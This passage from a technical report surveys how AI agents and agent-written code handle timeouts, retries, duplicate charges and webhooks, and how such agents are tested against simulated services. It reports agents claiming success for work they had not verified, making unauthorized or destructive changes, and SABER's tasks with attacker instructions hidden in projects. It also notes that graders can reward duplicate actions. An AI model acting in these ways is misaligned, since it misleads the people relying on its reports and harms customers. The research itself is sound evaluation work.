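Those starting rates don't show what the model would do by itself, because the baseline instructions told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A wrapper that adds a check does little for a model that already checks. When Li tested a similar wrapper on models that were free to check, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% exactly-once success, GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash rose from 59% to 62%.

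In a separate comparison, Mansoor and colleagues found that checking without retrying worked about as well as the full wrapper. It completed about 80% of tasks and caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. Retries completed some missing work but created more chances for faults to occur.

### Experiments in which agents left work undone

Agents can also fail by doing too little. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twelve of the tasks required a change to a simulated system, such as booking a train or submitting a refund. The agent's first request got a reply such as "pending", with a message that the result was not yet confirmed. The operation had taken effect in half the runs and not in the others.

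| Situation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

In 310 of the runs, the agent received a reply that didn't show whether its request had taken effect. It successfully checked first in 63 of these runs and successfully retried first in 12. In the other 235 it did neither, although every task provided the tools to check, and most of those runs ended with the agent submitting its work as finished. When the operation hadn't taken effect, none of those agents completed the task.

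Several of these models were weak even with normal replies, and three completed none of the 24 tasks in the full benchmark. But the strongest, Gemma 4 31B, also did worse after unclear replies, completing 12 of 24 runs, compared with 11 of the 12 tasks after normal replies. Duplicates were less common. When the operation had taken effect, agents broke one or more of the task's rules, including rules against duplicates, in at most 17 of 157 runs.

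*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) found that stronger models could leave work undone because of a few words in the instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to recover after an invoice, ticket or payment request timed out. The service accepted keys and had an accurate status query, so a safe retry was always possible. When the original write had not taken effect, the models completed it in only 39 of 576 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol typically checked the status, found that the write was missing and stopped.

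Retinraj then added two clarifications to the task, and the models completed 576 of 576. The definition explained that "exactly one" refers to the final effect and not to the number of attempts. The recovery procedure told the agent to check the status, check again if the write was in flight, retry with the original key if it was missing, and stop if it had taken effect. A follow-up experiment separated the two:

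| Added to the task | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 144 | 10 of 144 |
| Definition only | 144 of 144 | 132 of 144 |
| Procedure only | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Both | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |

The definition's success suggests that the models had treated "exactly one" as a limit on attempts. Without clarification, the two models recovered in only 9 of 144 runs even when the error messages were neutral, so the malicious advice in half of the experiment's error messages doesn't explain the failures.

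These results qualify the advice to ask for exactly-once behavior. In LIMBO, asking for it reduced duplicates without making agents abandon their tasks, but LIMBO's instructions also describe what should exist at the end, such as one post on each named platform. For the coffee shop, "each subscriber should end up with exactly one December charge" is safer than "send exactly one charge" because it allows a retry.

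### How wording changed a single decision

RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues, isolates the effect of wording by asking the model for one decision after a timeout. The model can retry, retry with a key, wait, stop, or leave the matter unresolved. In the main wording test, the prompt states the service's rules in full and supplies the original key, so retrying with that key is always right.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna also did so when it saw only the original key. When the prompt included a second, invalid key, Luna's answers depended on the label:

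| Label on the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried unsafely | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

An agent could come across an unrelated key like this in a log or an example. Some of the difference presumably comes from meaning, since "recovery key" sounds like something to use. But the disclaimer "not a recommendation" also made Luna less likely to use the correct key. The pattern held with three new phrasings of each kind, but the tests covered only four short tasks.

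A model that answers perfectly when the prompt states the rules can behave very differently when the prompt omits them. In another RetryBench test, the prompt offered no key and didn't explain that a "not found" result could be out of date. Terra retried in 93% of 384 decisions, although a retry could have duplicated the effect. Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was the first option listed.

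RetryBench also scores whether a retry was justified separately from whether it happened to work. There were no duplicates under either the "alternative" or the "unrelated" label, so a test that counted only duplicates would rate the two equally, even though 18 decisions under "unrelated" left work unresolved.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments put agents in different situations:

| Study | Models | What agents faced | Main failure |
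|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Nine, mostly frontier | Whole tasks, with an instruction to act exactly once | Duplicates after late commits and redelivery |
| Sun | Five open and commercial | Timeouts, with or without a query or key | Blind retries without a query or key |
| Mansoor and colleagues | One small model | An instruction to retry without checking | Duplicates |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fifteen open-weight | A "pending" reply instead of an error | Missing effects |
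| Retinraj | Two recent GPT models | An undefined "exactly one" | Missing effects |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.4 | One decision, with reasoning turned off | Depends on the wording |

An error prompts an agent to act, but an agent can mistake "pending" for success. This may be part of why Zhu and colleagues' agents so rarely followed up, though their models were also weaker than most of Li's.

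The number of decisions also matters. In one RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings also differ, but a model that declines to retry at first may later check, find nothing and retry. Deployers need a test with more than one step to predict how an agent will behave over a whole task.

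### Does the service matter more than the model?

Li concludes that when a check can't settle what happened, exactly-once behavior depends on the tool contract, which is what the service promises about each operation. Li used a statistical model of duplicates and estimated each factor's share of the variation it explained. When a check could settle the outcome, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, where a check couldn't, the contract accounted for 81% and the AI model for 8%. Li added this split later. The original plan was to analyze all these faults together, which gave 36% for the contract and 9% for the AI model.

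The 81% figure understates how much the model matters in late commits, because about half the runs behind it involved redelivery, where no model could change the outcome after sending a write without a key. For late commits alone, GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate was about a third of Grok 4.7's.

The balance also depends on how often each fault occurs, which LIMBO's designer chose and nobody has measured for real services. Suppose an agent encounters 1,000 timeouts on writes like LIMBO's, and every write eventually takes effect. Using the rates above, the expected number of duplicates would be:

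| Mix of faults | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| 95% lost replies, 5% late commits | About 33 | About 206 |
| Half lost replies, half late commits | About 283 | About 440 |

Switching to a better model prevents most of the duplicates if late commits are rare, but if they are common, even the best models can't do this without support from the service.

The experiment that added keys to every write is stronger evidence than the percentages, because Li changed only the services and the duplicates nearly disappeared. How much a real deployment would gain depends on what its services already offer. Stripe accepts a key with every charge, so the coffee shop's payments are closer to LIMBO's improved services, while a mail service without keys is closer to the original ones.

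Keys also depend on the service handling them correctly. Retinraj found six runs in which GPT-6 Luna resent a write after learning that it was still in progress. The original service reserved each key as soon as a request arrived, so these retries were harmless. Retinraj then replayed the six retries, without blocking any, against a simulated service that checked for a completed write but didn't reserve the key. All six caused a duplicate, even though each retry reused the original key.

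A good contract doesn't ensure that the work gets done, either. Retinraj's agents left 537 of 576 writes undone even though they had keys and an accurate status query. Changing the instructions fixed this without any change to the service. Li's conclusion therefore holds better for preventing duplicates than for completing tasks. For the coffee shop's charges, keys should come first, but the agent also needs to know when to retry.

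LIMBO doesn't test agents that write scripts to call a service, as coding agents commonly do. Its agents call tools one at a time, and the instructions for the production harnesses prohibit writing code. An agent in LIMBO can respond to each timeout as it happens. A coding agent that writes a script to bill 4,000 subscribers has to decide in advance what the script will do after a timeout, and the script will apply that decision to every charge.

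## Writing integration code that can safely run again

The code an agent writes has to handle lost replies, repeated messages and crashes without the agent's help, so a reviewer should check for the faults below before accepting it. Ordinary tests often miss these faults because the code works correctly until something fails or a message arrives twice.

| What the reviewer should require | What happens in production without it |
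|---|---|
| A stable idempotency key on each charge | Some customers pay twice after a network problem |
| A record of each notification, saved together with its effect | A repeated notification adds loyalty points twice |
| Handlers that work in any order | A canceled subscription becomes active again |
| A stored task for each outgoing email | A customer pays but gets no receipt, or gets several |
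| Retries that depend on the type of error | The job keeps resubmitting an expired card |
| Growing, randomized delays | The shop's retries prolong the service's outage |
| A limit on every loop | One customer gets thousands of emails |
| A record of each charge in a batch, saved before sending it | A rerun charges customers again |

### Repeated notifications

A webhook is a request that a service sends to the shop's server to report an event, such as a successful payment. The shop needs webhooks because some payments finish a day or two after the customer places an order. A handler is the code that receives these requests.

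Stripe warns that a handler may receive the same event more than once. If the shop's server doesn't return a success code, Stripe keeps resending the event for up to three days, even if the server has already processed it and its reply just didn't reach Stripe. Every delivery of an event has the same event ID, so the handler can recognize a repeat.

Suppose each payment earns the customer ten loyalty points and a receipt:

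```
# Wrong: every delivery adds points and sends an email
def on_payment_succeeded(event):
    check_signature(event)
    add_points(event.customer, 10)
    send_receipt(event.customer)
    return 200
```

The main sample handlers in Stripe's webhook guide also lack a duplicate check, although Stripe recommends one further down the page. An agent that copies a sample has to add the check itself.

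The handler should save the event's ID and its effect in one database transaction, a group of changes that the database either makes together or doesn't make at all:

```
# Right: the ID, the points and the email task are saved together
def on_payment_succeeded(event):
    check_signature(event)
    with database.transaction():
        if insert_new("events", event.id) and \
           insert_new("payments", event.payment_id):
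            add_points(event.customer, 10)
            add_task("receipt", key="receipt:" + event.payment_id)
    return 200
```

Here `insert_new` adds a row and returns false if the row already exists. A uniqueness rule in the database ensures that only one delivery can add the row, even when two arrive at the same moment. If the server crashes before the transaction commits, the database keeps neither the ID nor the points, so the next delivery can add both. If the server crashes after the commit, both are already saved, so the next delivery changes nothing.

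If the handler saved the ID in a separate step before adding the points, a crash between the two steps could lose the points, because the next delivery would look like a repeat. If it saved the ID afterward, a crash between the steps could cause the points to be added twice.

Sample code in Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* can lose an effect if the handler crashes. It marks an event "processing", does the work, marks the event "processed", and skips any event that has either mark. After a crash during the work, the event stays marked "processing", so the handler skips every later delivery of it. A shop that uses this pattern also needs a way to find old "processing" marks and finish the work.

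The check on the payment's ID covers the rarer case where Stripe generates two events with different IDs for the same change. *Stripe Webhooks in Production*, a post on a developer's blog, notes that this can happen with subscriptions and recommends that setting a subscription to active should do nothing if it is already active.

Stripe asks handlers to reply before doing any slow work. But if a handler replies before it has saved anything and then crashes, Stripe treats the event as delivered and doesn't resend it. A handler can reply quickly without losing the event by saving what the shop needs in a short transaction, then replying, and leaving the slow work for later. A handler that catches every error and returns 200 anyway will also lose events.

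### Notifications out of order

Services often don't guarantee that events will arrive in sequence. The e-commerce platform Fourthwall may report that an order has changed before it reports that the order exists, according to its *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices*.

Suppose a coffee subscriber switches from one bag to two and then cancels. If the "updated" event arrives after the "canceled" event, a handler that copies each event into the database marks the subscription active again. The next billing run then charges the customer despite the cancellation, and no error appears in the logs.

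The handler can treat each Stripe event as a sign that something changed, and retrieve the current subscription from Stripe. This is more reliable than sorting events by time, because Stripe records creation times in seconds and two events can have the same creation time. The handler should handle one event at a time for each subscription. Otherwise, two copies of it could retrieve different versions of the subscription and save the older one last.

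Some notifications never arrive. Fourthwall doesn't guarantee delivery and recommends regularly running a job that fetches the current data. Stripe lets a shop list undelivered events from the last 30 days and process them with a script. Stripe's automatic retries may deliver some of the same events while the script is running, so the script needs the same duplicate check as the handler.

### Emails and other effects outside the database

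Rolling back a database transaction doesn't unsend an email. If the handler sends the receipt inside the transaction and the transaction then fails, Stripe resends the event and the customer gets two receipts. If the handler waits until the transaction has committed, a crash before the email goes out leaves the customer without a receipt, because the handler treats the next delivery as a repeat and skips it.

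The right handler above instead saves a task, a database row describing the email to send. It saves the task in the same transaction as the payment, so the database can't contain the payment without the task. A separate program, the worker, sends the email and marks the task as done. Programmers call this pattern a transactional outbox.

The worker can also crash after sending the email but before marking the task done. When it restarts, it sends the email again. Each task therefore needs its own idempotency key, which the worker sends with the request. If the mail service doesn't accept keys, the stored task keeps the email from being lost, but the email may still be sent twice.

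One event can cause several effects, so the event's ID alone would be a poor key. freeCodeCamp describes a typical handler that performs five or six operations after a payment, involving three or four external services. Each external operation should be a separate task with its own key, such as `receipt:` or `shipment:` followed by the payment's ID, so that if the shipment request fails, the worker retries only the shipment. AWS recommends giving each step in a workflow the workflow's key or one derived from it.

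### Which errors to retry

A retry is useful only if the same request might succeed later. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, retries rate-limit replies and temporary errors but never failed authentication or invalid requests. A write must also be safe to repeat, and *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, advises against retrying operations that aren't idempotent. For the billing job, that gives these rules:

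| Reply | What the code should do |
|---|---|
| Timeout or dropped connection | Retry with the same key, or look up the result if there is no key |
| Server error | Follow the service's own rules, which may require looking up the result |
| "Too many requests" | Wait as long as the service asks, then retry with the same key |
| Invalid request or failed authentication | Stop and report the error |
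| Expired card or wrong card number | Stop and ask the customer for new card details |

Retry code can easily mishandle card declines. Stripe's *Reading the signals* describes a business whose authorization rate (the share of card payments that banks approve) appeared to be 43% but was above 90%. The rate looked low because the business's code kept resubmitting declined payments that could not succeed, such as those on expired cards. For example, if 92 of 100 cards work and the code submits each of the other 8 fifteen times, only 92 of 212 attempts succeed, which is 43%.

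The reviewer also needs to check the client library's default retry settings. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) reports that Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI software, sets three retries by default for calls to OpenAI. Another framework, LangChain4j, has no retry setting in its streaming client for OpenAI.

Every request also needs a timeout, or a lost reply could leave the job waiting forever. *Resilient Microservices* suggests setting it slightly above the time in which 95% of requests finish. That would be too short for charges, because nearly 5% of requests would exceed the limit even on a normal day, and a run of 4,000 charges could leave almost 200 with unknown outcomes.

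### Delays and limits on attempts

The wait between attempts should grow after each failure and include a random element. One common formula, with times in seconds, is:

```
wait = random(0, min(60, 2 ** attempt))
```

After the third failure, for example, the program waits between 0 and 8 seconds. If the service's reply includes a `Retry-After` header, the program should wait at least as long as the header specifies.

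In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) found 113 retry settings in popular open-source Python projects. Of these, 31% retried with no delay, and only one randomized its delay. Of the 73 settings that specified a number of retries, 44% allowed more than five. The study covers only 23 projects and doesn't separate code written by people from code written by AI.

Retries add load just when a service is struggling. If each request fails with probability *p* and a program retries up to *n* times, the service receives on average

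1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ

requests for each one the program needed. When half of all requests fail and the program retries three times, that is 1.875 requests. If three services call each other in a chain and each follows the same policy, the last one could receive up to 6.6 times its normal load.

Retries can still do harm even with growing, randomized delays between them. Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services in which three were failing at once. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With delayed retries, only 41.5% did, because the retries competed with new requests for limited capacity. The retries added only 34% to the load, since full queues turned requests away. Adding a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests for 30 seconds once half of them fail, kept the load close to normal and brought the success rate nearly back to its level without retries.

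The billing job therefore needs a limit for the whole run as well as for each request. With three retries per charge, a job that stops after failing to charge 20 customers in a row makes 80 attempts during an outage instead of 16,000.

### Loops that don't stop

A loop can also run away when every request succeeds. This one looks reasonable:

```
while not is_paid(customer):
    charge(customer, 2000)
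```

But suppose the shop marks a customer as paid only when Stripe's webhook arrives. If the webhook takes a minute to arrive and each charge takes two seconds, the loop charges the customer about 30 times, for a total of $600. A stable key would reduce this to one charge.

Retry loops that send email can be worse because many mail services don't accept idempotency keys. Suppose the mail service returns code 202 when it accepts an email, but the agent's code treats only 200 as success. A loop that retries every second will send the customer 3,600 receipts in an hour.

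An event handler can trigger itself in a loop if it makes the kind of change it responds to. For example, if a handler for "customer updated" events updates the customer, that update triggers another event, which runs the handler again. Checking event IDs doesn't help because each event is new. The handler should write only when the value would change.

Every loop needs a maximum number of attempts and a deadline, and the program should store the attempt count with the task. A count held only in memory returns to zero when the server restarts, so a task that crashes the server could run indefinitely. When a task reaches its limit, the program should mark it as failed and leave it for a person. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for repairing software projects that makes up to three attempts at each problem and stops after five cycles overall.

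### A script that crashes after 312 of 500 charges

Suppose a script charges 500 of the coffee shop's customers $20 each for a holiday gift box. It crashes just after charging customer 312, and someone runs it again.

**No record.** The script starts again from the first customer. It charges 312 people twice, and the shop has to refund $6,240.

Suppose a script records each charge after making it. If it crashes after charging customer 312 but before recording that charge, its records end at customer 311, and the rerun charges customer 312 again. Without any records, the rerun would charge all 312 customers again. One duplicate does much less harm, but it is also harder to notice. If the script charges 20 customers at the same time, up to 20 could pay twice.

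Before charging anyone, the script saves a row for each of the 500 customers with the amount and a key such as `gift-box-2026:cust-312`. Just before each charge, it marks the row as "sending" and saves the time, then marks it as "done" after the reply. The rerun skips the 311 finished rows and resends customer 312's request with the saved key. Stripe recognizes the key and returns the original result, and the script continues with customer 313.

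| Script | Records after the crash | Requests in the rerun | Customers charged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | None | 500 | 312 |
| Record after each charge | 311 done | 189 | 1 |
| Record and key before each charge | 311 done, 1 sending, 188 waiting | 189, including one that Stripe recognizes as a repeat | 0 |

Without a key, or more than 24 hours after the first attempt, the script would have to look up customer 312's charge before continuing.

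The saved list also prevents the rerun from selecting different customers, though the script should still check whether anyone has canceled. Sometimes a script that seems to have crashed is only stuck, so rerunning it may leave two copies running at once. Each copy should claim a row in a single database step before working on it.

Coding agents can also repeat writes when code they have just written fails partway through. Trofimov and Novikov identified 1,897 such failures in 13,988 recorded runs on simulated apps. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and issued the earlier writes again. An ordinary programming error could stop the code and lead to this, even if no reply was lost.

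They examined a sample of cases in which the database confirmed that some writes had taken effect, and estimate that the agent's recovery did lasting harm in 24.6% of such cases. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs used older models, and nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, so the rate may differ for current agents. Saved records also help with recovery, because a rewritten script can read the same rows as the one that failed.

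### How often AI-written code has these faults

The 2025 and 2026 studies of generated API code measure skills related to avoiding double charges, mishandled webhooks and endless retries, but they don't report how often these failures occur. Their results are a reason for caution.

Some studies test one request at a time. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (2025) introduced WAPIIBench, a set of 395 tasks in which a model writes a single call to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar. The models got most of them wrong. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues restricted a model's output to what the service's specification allows, which eliminated invalid addresses, methods and arguments. But a valid charge request can charge a customer twice if the program sends it twice, and the benchmark doesn't test for that.

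Studies of whole programs come closer. In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026), Codex and Claude Code passed about 98% of tests on average when they built services from scratch. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted a service as a success only if it passed every test, and the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 16 of 56 services. The two results are compatible because BackendForge has about 141 tests per service, so a service that passed 98% of them would still fail about three. Models most often failed on behavior such as keeping data consistent, carrying side effects through and completing workflows with several steps. The study doesn't report how many of these failures involved duplicates, and newer models may do better.

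The most relevant benchmark, *Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on adding Alipay payments to existing projects and on making integrations safer against problems such as duplicate notifications and unsafe refunds. On the safety tasks, the code met 97% of the requirements checked by end-to-end tests, but only 61% of those assessed by a model reviewing payment safety. The two methods checked different requirements, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how much of the code was unsafe. There is no separate score for duplicate notifications. Giving the agents Alipay's integration guide raised their overall scores by 10 percentage points on average.

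Audits of existing code can miss side effects that repeat when the code runs again. Khalid and colleagues checked 499 public projects against rules for production readiness, and every project broke at least one critical rule. The areas they list include credentials, security and monitoring, but not retries or duplicate effects, so a project could pass the audit and still charge customers twice. The study also doesn't establish how many of the projects AI had written.

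Coding agents also sometimes choose outdated APIs. In Stripe's *Advancing developer craft*, Michelle Bu, who leads API design at the company, describes asking Claude Code to set up subscriptions. It suggested an API that Stripe had deprecated in 2019. Bu says agents also consistently choose PaymentIntents over a newer and simpler way to build a checkout, and that such outdated advice spreads quickly across thousands of projects. Using an older API doesn't necessarily make code unsafe to run again, but a more complex integration gives the shop more code to get right. Stripe gives no figure for how often these choices cause duplicate charges.

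Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* reports that agents ignored warnings in API replies and almost never read guidance inside installed packages. They responded to errors that stopped their work and to instructions already in their prompts. The coffee shop's owner should therefore put these requirements in the agent's instructions and in tests that fail when the code violates them.

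## Testing agents and their code against simulated services

The coffee shop's owner has two things to test: the agent while it works, and the billing job it leaves behind. Both tests need a stand-in for the payment service, so that a mistake costs nobody any money. The procedure is the same for both:

1. Choose a stand-in for each external service.
2. Put every stand-in into a known starting state.
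3. Run the task, adding a fault such as a lost reply in some runs.
4. Wait for delayed requests to take effect, then compare the whole final state with the changes the task allowed.
5. Repeat until there are enough runs to support a conclusion.

### Choosing a stand-in

A mock is test code that returns a prepared reply instead of contacting the service. It can return any error the programmer thinks of, but most mocks keep no record of earlier requests. If the billing job charges a customer twice, a simple mock returns "charge succeeded" twice and the test passes. Asif, Puerto and colleagues (2026) write in *MockMaster* that hand-written mocks are also brittle and typically cover only a small fraction of a service's possible behaviors. Their system generates mocks from an API's specification and runs the same test repeatedly with different replies, including failures.

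Recorded replies are real responses that a programmer saved earlier and plays back. Their format is realistic, but they include only the exchanges that took place during recording. If the new code sends a retry that the original program never sent, the recording has no reply for it.

A provider's test mode, such as Stripe's sandbox, runs the provider's own software. It can show whether the service accepts a request and recognizes a repeated idempotency key. Test modes can rarely produce lost replies on demand, but the owner can create them with a proxy like the one described earlier for holding keys. The proxy can forward a charge and drop the reply, hold the charge for 90 seconds, or forward it twice. Because the provider's own software handles these requests, the test shows whether the customer would have paid twice.

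A stateful simulator imitates the service and keeps its own database, so each request affects later ones. LIMBO's six services work this way. A simulator can produce faults inside the service, such as a batch that stops halfway. It can also use a simulated clock, so testing what happens after a key expires takes seconds instead of a day.

| Stand-in | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
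| Mock | Wrong requests, and poor handling of errors its author included | Duplicates, unless it counts requests |
| Recorded replies | Trouble with real reply formats | Anything absent from the recording, such as a new retry |
| Provider's test mode | Requests the service rejects, and mishandled keys | Lost or late requests, unless a proxy creates them |
| Stateful simulator | Duplicates, late commits, redelivery and half-finished batches | Differences between the simulator and the real service |

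Those differences can be numerous. *ClawsBench* (2026) uses simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services. By comparing the simulators' replies with replies from real accounts, its developers found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks in the real APIs. The comparison has to cover values as well as format, because a simulated charge of 0 cents can have the same format as a real charge of 2,000 cents. *MIRAGE* (2026) distinguishes between the two in its scoring.

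A simulator's designer may also leave out effects on purpose. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar that omit internal side effects such as notifications, because the agent can't see them. That is reasonable for measuring how well an agent uses an API, but a coffee shop that tested its change of delivery day this way wouldn't learn that the change emails every customer. The shop's simulator should record each outgoing message as an effect.

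### Setting the starting state

The starting state should include things the agent or its code could wrongly change. To test December's billing, the owner might create five customers: three who are active and owe $20, one who has canceled, and one who has already paid. With only the first three, the test couldn't detect a job that charges canceled customers.

The test should fully restore the simulated service's state before each run. Otherwise, a charge left over from one run could make the next appear to have succeeded or to have made a duplicate charge.

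### Comparing the whole final state

The benchmark AppWorld shows how to check a final state and how such a check can fall short. Agents write code to operate simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld has 750 tasks and 101 database tables with data on about 100 users. After each task, hand-written tests examine the database.

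Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, audited these tests. In one task, the agent must send a Venmo payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. The tests check that:

- only the expected tables changed
- nobody edited or deleted an existing payment request
- each new request matches the share its receiver owes

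The first two checks are for collateral damage, meaning changes the user didn't ask for. The third can miss a repeated request. Abrich repeated the last request in the correct solution, so one coworker received two requests. The tests still passed because they match requests by receiver and don't count them.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat added no recorded change in 11 templates. It did add a change in the other five, which AppWorld's tests detected in three templates and missed in two. Adding a count to the tests for those two templates let them detect the repeat without rejecting any correct run. The tests also rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Abrich wrote the altered runs after reading the tests, so these results don't estimate how often AppWorld's scores are wrong.

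The gap could also affect how models learn. Abrich found three published training methods that calculate rewards from AppWorld's tests and use a task set that includes the work dinner. All three would give the duplicate the same reward as the correct solution, so training would not discourage it.

A stricter approach is to treat every unexpected change as a failure. In Agent-Diff, the grader compares the full database before and after a task. Each difference must match an expected change or involve a field the task explicitly ignores, such as a timestamp. For the coffee shop's five customers, such a rule could read:

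```
charges:   3 added, $20 each, one for each of customers 1, 2 and 3
payments:  3 added, one for each charge
emails:    3 sent, one receipt for each charge
ignore:    created_at, updated_at
otherwise: fail
```

Even this comparison misses changes that cancel out, such as when the agent creates a customer record and then deletes it. The simulator therefore also needs a log of every effect, like LIMBO's effect ledger.

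Agents make unrequested changes much less often when the request is clear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorized. For tasks with a clear request, the figure was 4.1%. The study counts identical changes only once, so sending an authorized email twice would not count as a violation. To catch repeated changes, a test needs to specify which changes are permitted and how many times each may occur.

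The checking code can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that replayed the correct solution in the agent's database and didn't undo it. A second grading therefore passed any run whose only fault was a wrong database. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes planting known damage to confirm that the comparison detected it. The coffee shop's owner can do the same by adding a fourth charge by hand and changing an unrelated customer's address. If the check misses either change, it needs fixing before anyone tests an agent with it.

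### Stripe's integration benchmark

In March 2026, Stripe published a benchmark that tests agents with its real software in test mode. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho) describes 11 environments, each with a codebase, databases and test API keys. The tasks include moving a shop to a newer checkout page and upgrading Stripe's client library.

Most graders test the finished software through API calls or an automated browser. Some also inspect the objects the software created in Stripe. After a test purchase, for example, a grader checks for a successful Checkout Session, Stripe's record of a customer's visit to the payment page. This is much better evidence than a message on the shop's own page, but a grader that checks only that a successful session exists would also pass code that created two.

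Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that covered both the server and the web page. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe features. Both models are now several versions old. In a July benchmark by the payment company Paddle (2026), a group of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, met 97% of the criteria without extra help.

After upgrading the client library in Stripe's benchmark, some agents sent a request with an invented customer ID and received an HTTP 400 error. They concluded that the code worked because it had returned "a proper Stripe error". The error showed only that Stripe had received and rejected the request, so the code that handles real customers could still be broken. A more successful agent created test customers first and used them to check the upgrade. The owner should accept a test only if it produces the intended object,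 such as a charge for the right amount.

Neither company reports how often the finished code duplicates an effect. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* quotes practitioners who say many agent evaluations still miss idempotency and retries. Paddle's *LLM benchmark* covers repeated notifications, but it grades code with text searches and a model as judge. Delivering the notification twice and counting the effects would be a more direct test.

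### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error during a test to see how the software responds. When testing for duplicate effects, it matters whether the error comes before or after the write. For example, if a simulated payment service returns a timeout and never runs the charge, retrying is correct because there is no earlier charge to duplicate. The test can expose an unsafe retry only if the timeout comes after a completed charge or before a delayed one.

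*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks with injected faults, including timeouts, "too many requests" errors and partial replies. In the published algorithm, an injected timeout returns an error without running the tool, so a retry can't duplicate an action. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, which suggests that they retry but doesn't show whether they avoid duplicating actions when they do.

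Agents did worst with "too many requests" errors, passing 93.75% of runs. But each type of fault had only 80 runs, so the difference is five failures against one and could easily be due to chance. The two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old. Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. Gemini's pass rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added distractions or corrections.

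AgentChaos (2026) instead disrupts the connection between an agent and its language model. Its developers tried its 65 fault settings on five agent systems with four models. The share of tasks completed at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did more harm than the most obvious failures because they passed through without an error. A truncated reply could, for example, cut off the end of a script. Deployers need a different tool to test what happens when a payment service's reply goes missing.

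Agents handle visible errors much better than plausible but wrong information. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests agents by changing the replies that tools return. Across five setups, agents passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned poor data.

The hardest fault to notice is a success message for an action that never happened. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included this fault in tests of simulated airline bookings, where the tool discarded a change to a reservation but returned "success". An agent could discover this by rereading the reservation, but some did so only after telling the customer that the flight had changed.

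Across all the faults they studied, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and also received evidence against it. The evidence came too late in 27 of these runs, but in the other 17 the agent already had it when it relied on the false information. Requiring a read-back before the agent reports success could help when the evidence would otherwise come too late, but not when the agent overlooks what it has read.

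### SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) places hazards in a coding agent's workspace instead of injecting errors. Each of the 716 tasks runs in an isolated container with real files, databases and project history. A run counts as harmful if the agent uses a command or tool call listed as unsafe for that task, or if it damages files, leaks data or changes access without authorization. A second model checks for harm that these rules miss.

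In 289 tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project. The other tasks involve no attacker:

| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can choose a safe or a risky method, such as changing one table or resetting the whole database | 60.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| A file in the project warns that the request is unsafe as it stands | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

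These rates are far higher than the 8.2% failure rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 4.6 in its test of destructive behavior, but the tests differ. SABER puts a hazard in every task, and Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent couldn't do the task or refused it unnecessarily. With those runs excluded, Opus 4.6's overall rate, including the tasks with an attacker, was 54.7%. It was about 47% of all runs. A deployer can conclude that agents often miss written warnings, but shouldn't expect harm in half of ordinary sessions.

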